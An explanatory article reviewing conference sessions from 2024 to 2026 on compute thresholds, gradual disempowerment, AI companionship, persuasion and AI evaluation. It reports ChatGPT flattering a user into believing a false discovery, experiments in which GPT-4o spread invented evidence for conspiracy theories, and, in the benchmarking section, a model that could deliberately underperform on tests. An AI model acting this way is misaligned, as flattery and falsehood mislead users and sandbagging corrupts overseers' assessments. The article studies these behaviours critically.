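The rest of the 2024 programme was mostly about AI's effects on society. Peter Loewen and Ray Perrault were to discuss Stanford's AI Index and the institute's forthcoming survey of global public opinion on AI. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, and Huili Chen, who studies social robots, had a session on how people and machines should coexist. A panel on industry started from the observation that a new technology can take a generation to change how economies work. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University gave the closing lecture, "From ballots to bots", on AI's role in democratic societies.

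### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Safety cases and evaluations take a lot of work, so regulators need a way to decide which models require them. One way is to set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a law or policy places extra duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, note that the two thresholds served different purposes and that many other policy proposals also use compute thresholds.

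Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised these thresholds by video link on 29 May 2025. In her keynote, "The slow death of scaling", she argued that making models bigger brings less and less improvement and that training compute is a poor guide to risk, though evidence for one claim isn't always evidence for the other.

The Varsity quotes her as saying that doubling a model's compute now brings "a measly two percentage points" of performance. The standard scaling laws, which relate compute to *loss*, a model's average error in predicting text, also show diminishing returns. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute then cuts the loss by about 3.4%, since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Scaling can still be worthwhile, because a small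 cut in loss can bring a useful new ability.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute, and this matters more for policy. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁶ ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10²⁵. That is an eighth of the old American threshold, and about three months later the figure falls below the European one too. A model as capable as those regulators once thought worth watching would then fall below a fixed threshold.

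In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach gives an example from Hooker's later paper on the subject, in which Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The comparison is somewhat misleading about thresholds, which are based on the number of operations, not parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which a model trains. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By this estimate, Llama-3 8B used nearly a fifth as much compute as Falcon, with about 4% as many parameters.

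*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to get around a compute threshold. A model can become more capable by using more compute when it answers a question, which doesn't add to its training compute. A developer can use a large model to teach a smaller one. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Hooker had already concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

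Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider them an imperfect tool and not sufficient alone. They see thresholds as a first filter, because a developer can easily count the operations in a training run, whereas testing every model for dangerous abilities would be impractical. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, likewise describe thresholds as a way to pre-select models for evaluation, reporting and monitoring. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

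That last point is a good reason to keep a threshold, but only as an early warning. If a very large model can help design a weapon, regulators learn of the danger before models trained with less compute catch up. The threshold doesn't cover those later models. European law leaves some room to regulate them, since it also allows models to be classified by other indicators and benchmarks, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out.

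A fixed threshold may also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* suggests thresholds that change over time, combined with other ways of choosing models. Cohere sells language models and so has an interest in where regulators set the threshold, but its proposal is close to what Heim and Koessler want. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a regulator should trust the threshold as a first filter.

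Hooker's claim about policy could hold even if her claim about scaling were wrong. If better methods made the largest models improve faster than before, scaling would still work, but models would also gain more ability from each operation, so a fixed threshold would go out of date sooner.

### Governing models and holding agents to account

Before Hooker's talk, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had discussed how to govern the most advanced models and balance innovation against risk. Rajkumar was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has described a danger that a threshold for individual models could easily miss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her account as one in which less severe harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption,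 accumulate and weaken society until it collapses.

In the afternoon, Megan Ma of Stanford and Atrisha Sarkar of Western University discussed who is responsible when an AI agent makes a harmful decision. The programme lists liability, bias, power and gaps in regulation among the session's topics. Suppose an agent books expensive flights for the wrong week. The customer gave a vague instruction, the travel company let the agent spend money without asking, and the developer trained it to guess when in doubt. Each can blame the others, and the agent can't pay. One plausible rule would make the company that deploys an agent responsible for it, much as employers often are for their staff, and let that company recover its losses from the developer.

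### How people could lose influence without a takeover

David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist who was also working on Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the closing keynote. He named it after *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper he had written with five others, and the keynote's abstract follows the paper closely. The term refers to people losing influence over society as AI replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover. This could happen even if each AI system did just what its owner asked.

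Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Another, which they think may matter even more, is that institutions have always needed people's work and cooperation to function. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that insists on human decisions will tend to lose to competitors that don't. Workers and employers may also stop investing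 in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the change.

People might remain comfortable for some time. In the milder version of the scenario, they live well on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving many who cannot afford even necessities although the economy looks rich.

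States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers reasons to educate them and extend their rights. The paper compares a future state funded by taxes from AI with a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has less need to listen to its citizens. An automated police force would remove another check on the state, since human officers can refuse an order.

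Norway is an awkward case for this comparison because it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. However, it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens and relies on their work. Its history suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but doesn't show what would happen to a state that no longer needed its people.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies produced similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The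 harm was small, but the persona spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

The paper argues that people can't count on the state to protect them from the economy, or on culture to restrain the state, because influence between these areas can just as well do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If automation takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people from starving, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that many people might then feel forced to become something like full-time activists, pressing the government to give their own group more.

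Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports four steps that Duvenaud has proposed: tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation. Tracking is the most definite of these. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for instance, AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

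Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the paper leaves out most of what people would do in response. In his reading, its feedback loops only make matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. If people expect AI to take their livelihoods, conflict may break out long before AI could do so. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the anticipation of advanced AI a "social singularity". It could slow the adoption of AI, reverse it or make it develop differently from country to country.

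Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people might notice and try to coordinate but still fail, because the pressures reinforce one another. A country that limits automation may fall behind its rivals, companies will use their profits to oppose the limits, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow.

This answer shows how resistance could fail, but not that it probably would. Jedlička makes the paper sound more one-sided than it is. It does discuss protest, regulation and redistribution, though largely to explain their limits. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' work, so people have the most power to resist early on, when they have lost little and the danger is easiest to dismiss.

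Rivalry between states could also undo early resistance. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a follow-up workshop in July 2025 where the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. That condition may be more realistic than it sounds, because the United States and China are far ahead in AI. But the model shows only that a good outcome could be stable, and the two countries would still have to reach it.

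## 2026: AI companions, persuasion and the testing of machine cognition

The sixth edition, on 13 May 2026, was about what changes when AI systems act as "social actors" as well as tools. It began with single conversations, in which a person confides in a chatbot or lets it change their mind, whereas the 2025 conference had closed with gradual disempowerment, which concerns whole societies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute later said the day was about public discourse, trust in institutions and the boundary between technical systems and social life. The programme describes what each session was meant to discuss, and the speakers' published work contains the evidence and arguments they could draw on.

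### Hill's reporting on life with chatbots

Kashmir Hill, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the opening keynote speaker. According to the institute's programme, her talk, "Artificial agents, real relationships", would draw on her reporting to explore what happens when software begins to function as a "someone".

In January 2025 Hill wrote about a married woman in her twenties who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend and often talked to it for more than 20 hours a week. The chatbot could keep only a limited amount of conversation in memory, so she regularly lost the version she knew. Each time, she grieved and had to recreate it.

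In August 2025 Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman analysed the chat history from another case, that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. In about 300 hours of conversation over three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous uses. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini chatbot, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

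At a Harvard event in October 2025, Hill spoke of "an unprecedented, global psychological experiment on human beings" (Berkman Klein Center, *NYT Journalist Kashmir Hill Warns Emotional Reliance on AI Could Blur Boundaries*, 2025). She also called chatbots that never contradict their users "yes-man technology". Her cases show what can happen, but not how often, since reporters look for striking stories. They also lack the comparison group that a real experiment would have. The researchers in the next session had run experiments with comparison groups.

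### Why people rate AI sympathy highly and still want it from humans

Hill returned as respondent in a session with the psychologists Thomas Costello of Carnegie Mellon University and Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, moderated. The session's topic was what makes artificial agents effective at both emotional connection and persuasion, and the programme cited their capacity for "personalized, patient interaction". The research suggests that they are effective at each for rather different reasons.

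In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, along with replies to them. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those written by people, even when the people were trained crisis responders and even when labels showed who had written each reply. One reason was that the AI's replies conveyed more understanding and care. However, the participants were judging replies to somebody else's experiences, which may differ from receiving a reply about one's own.

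Perry's studies put participants in that position. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Perry and colleagues had 6,282 people in nine studies describe their own emotional situations. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected the supposed human had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

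These findings are compatible because the studies compared different things. Inzlicht and his colleagues compared texts by different writers, whereas Perry and her colleagues kept the writer the same and changed who people thought it was. Suppose that AI wording adds one point to a rating and a human name adds half a point. A reply openly written by AI would then score higher than one openly written by a human, but the same AI text would score even higher with a human name on it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found a similar split between ratings and choices in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

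Perry has argued that human empathy is meaningful partly because it takes effort. A friend who stays on the phone at midnight gives up sleep, which is evidence that they care about the caller in particular. A chatbot attends to everyone equally and gives up nothing to do so. Inzlicht has defended empathic AI in print on almost the same grounds, arguing that a system that never tires can help people whom exhausted or biased humans neglect. Both points are sound, but they apply to different people. Someone who turns to a chatbot may lose something if they have a friend to call, but probably not otherwise.

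It is harder to tell whether using a chatbot makes people less likely to call a friend. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

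The evidence about flattery is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI. When it took their side, they became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval will therefore tend to reward flattery. This is the same problem as the cleaning robot's, with approval in place of litter. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the philosopher Karina Vold and two colleagues are leading a three-year, US$3.6 million project on designing AI for long-term well-being instead of short-term satisfaction.

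### Costello's experiments on conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether facts can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists have often explained these beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a feeling of control. If that were the whole explanation, facts should have little effect. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their belief from 0 to 100. In the first of two studies, 60% of the believers then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue them out of it. The other 40%, the control group, talked with the same model about a neutral topic. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

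Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. About 27% of the first group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers found no significant change when they asked again after ten days and after two months. In the second study the effect was 12.3 points, but only about 6 points for people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

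Those figures come from an analysis that contained errors. In 2026 *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 participants instead of 2,190, and the overall reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding looks secure, though the exact figures for each study may shift a little.

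Later experiments looked at why the conversations work. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people to see whether the supposed speaker matters. According to the science communication group ScienceUpFirst, the effect holds whether people believe they are talking to a human or an AI. Sympathy apparently depends more on its source, since in Perry's results the same words lost some of their value when attributed to an AI.

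*Just the facts* reports an eight-arm experiment with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted through most changes to the conversation, but not when the AI was told to persuade without facts and evidence. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI that talked to Republicans who believed the 2020 election was fraudulent. One tailored its information to the person's claims, and the other also appealed to their values. Both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

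If information is what persuades people, false information may persuade them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The AI in the first three studies was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of false claims when it argued for |
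|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

On average, the AI could mislead people about as well as it could inform them, and the standard model's safeguards did little to prevent this. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence. But debunking produced more very large changes. When the model had no safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

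The instruction to be accurate greatly reduced the effect, because a model that had to avoid falsehoods could offer much less support for a false theory. It didn't eliminate the effect, though. Nearly all the theories were false, so a model can evidently still mislead people with mostly accurate claims, for instance by describing real government secrecy and leaving out everything else. Whoever runs the chatbot also decides whether to include the instruction, and a propagandist would leave it out. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, but that doesn't protect people from propagandists who can use another model.

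The false beliefs were easy to correct in the laboratory. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the study without safeguards, belief then fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. Outside the laboratory, nobody sends such a correction, and Brooks got his only because he thought to ask another chatbot. Because the researchers corrected the false beliefs quickly, they can't say how long those beliefs would have lasted.

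### How to test a machine's abilities

The next session, "Benchmarking minds", was about how to evaluate the cognitive capacities of general-purpose AI. The speakers were José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Cambridge and Valencia who joined by video link, and Raphaël Millière, an Oxford philosopher. Vold moderated. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions, usually scored as a single percentage. That percentage is a poor guide to how a system will do on a different task, because it doesn't show which abilities the questions required.

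Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to rate the tasks as well as the systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo, describe the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. A language model uses the written descriptions of these scales to rate each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. The researchers then measure how often an AI system succeeds at each level. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

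Take two systems and only two scales. System A has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in legal knowledge, and system B has the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hard reasoning questions and hard legal questions, they may get the same total. Now a tenant asks whether a clause in a lease is valid, a question that demands 3 in legal knowledge and very little reasoning. A simple formula for the chance of success is:

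chance = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(demand − ability))

Here *e* is about 2.718. For system A the exponent is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives a chance of about 27%. For system B it is 3 − 4 = −1, which gives about 73%. The total score would have made the choice between them look unimportant. Zhou and colleagues train a separate program to predict success from all 18 ratings at once, rather than using this formula. The program predicts well even for tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

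Rating the questions also exposes weaknesses in the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that one set of civil service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also depended heavily on specialised knowledge, so a system could reason well and still fail. The method assumes that the system performs as well as it can. A model that detected a test and deliberately underperformed would get a misleadingly low profile.

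In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and the philosopher Charles Rathkopf warn against using human thought as the standard for all thought. This is the opposite of an error many people warn about, treating AI as more human than it is. They describe two forms of the bias. In one, researchers conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the task caused the failure. For example, some language models did worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did better than the people.

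The other form is to dismiss a success because the model reached it in an unhuman way. A calculator can add, even though it doesn't carry the one as a schoolchild does. Millière and Rathkopf accept that a correct answer doesn't always show real ability, since a model may have memorised it or found a shortcut that fails elsewhere. They want researchers to combine careful behavioural tests with studies of the mechanism inside the model. Their warning also applies to Hernández-Orallo's scales, because people wrote the descriptions of what makes a task demanding, and a task that is demanding for a person may be easy for a machine, or the reverse.

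Human standards are still useful for testing AI. People decide how much to trust a system partly by assuming that if it can do hard things, it can do easy ones. Testing whether that assumption is safe requires questions that people find easy, whatever the result shows about the machine's mind.

A system can also score high and still be unreliable. A score based on a single try at each question doesn't show whether the system would get the same question right again, which matters to anyone who relies on an AI agent for a long task. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, a 20-step task will succeed only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

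The programme also included the question of whether AI systems have an "inner life". These tests cannot settle it, because they measure what a system can do. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are also weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who describe theirs.

### Trust and misinformation

The afternoon panel on trust in AI agents consisted of Tobias Blanke of the University of Amsterdam, Beth Coleman of the University of Toronto and Malcolm Langford of the University of Oslo. The programme described trust as a continuing negotiation between people, algorithms and institutions that no technical measure can capture, and called for attention to specific fields such as healthcare and the justice system. Coleman leads the working group that inspired the panel. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group*, the group's members examine the social,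 technical and institutional conditions that make AI trustworthy and influence public confidence. The institute says the white paper on trust that Coleman led also treats the subject as a problem for many disciplines.

Costello's later experiments are a good reason to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In the study without safeguards, people's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more among those the AI had argued *into* a conspiracy theory. These people also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative. A hospital or court that measured only people's trust in its AI system could therefore mistake a persuasive system for a reliable one. It would do better to check the system's decisions and give people a way to challenge them, which was also the lesson of the 2022 session on bail and medical devices.

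The last session dealt with misinformation. Jevin West, co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, was to examine how generative AI amplifies narratives and makes it harder to tell authentic communication from synthetic. He spoke alongside the Toronto historian L.K. Bertram, and David Lie moderated. Bertram teaches a course comparing AI with the steam engine, the telegraph and the railway. The telegraph is a useful comparison for misinformation because it carried false reports as fast as true ones, and newspapers had to work out which sources to believe.

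AI's biggest effect is probably on the time it takes to argue. Refuting a false claim used to take far longer than inventing one, and a chatbot can now do either in seconds. One result from Costello and colleagues' experiments is hopeful for public debate. They asked participants to write mock social media posts about their theory. Those who had talked to the debunking AI wrote much more accurate posts, while the AI that promoted the theory had little effect. People may be slower to repeat a new suspicion in public than to adopt it in private. But propagandists don't need to persuade anyone to post for them, since the same models can write the posts.
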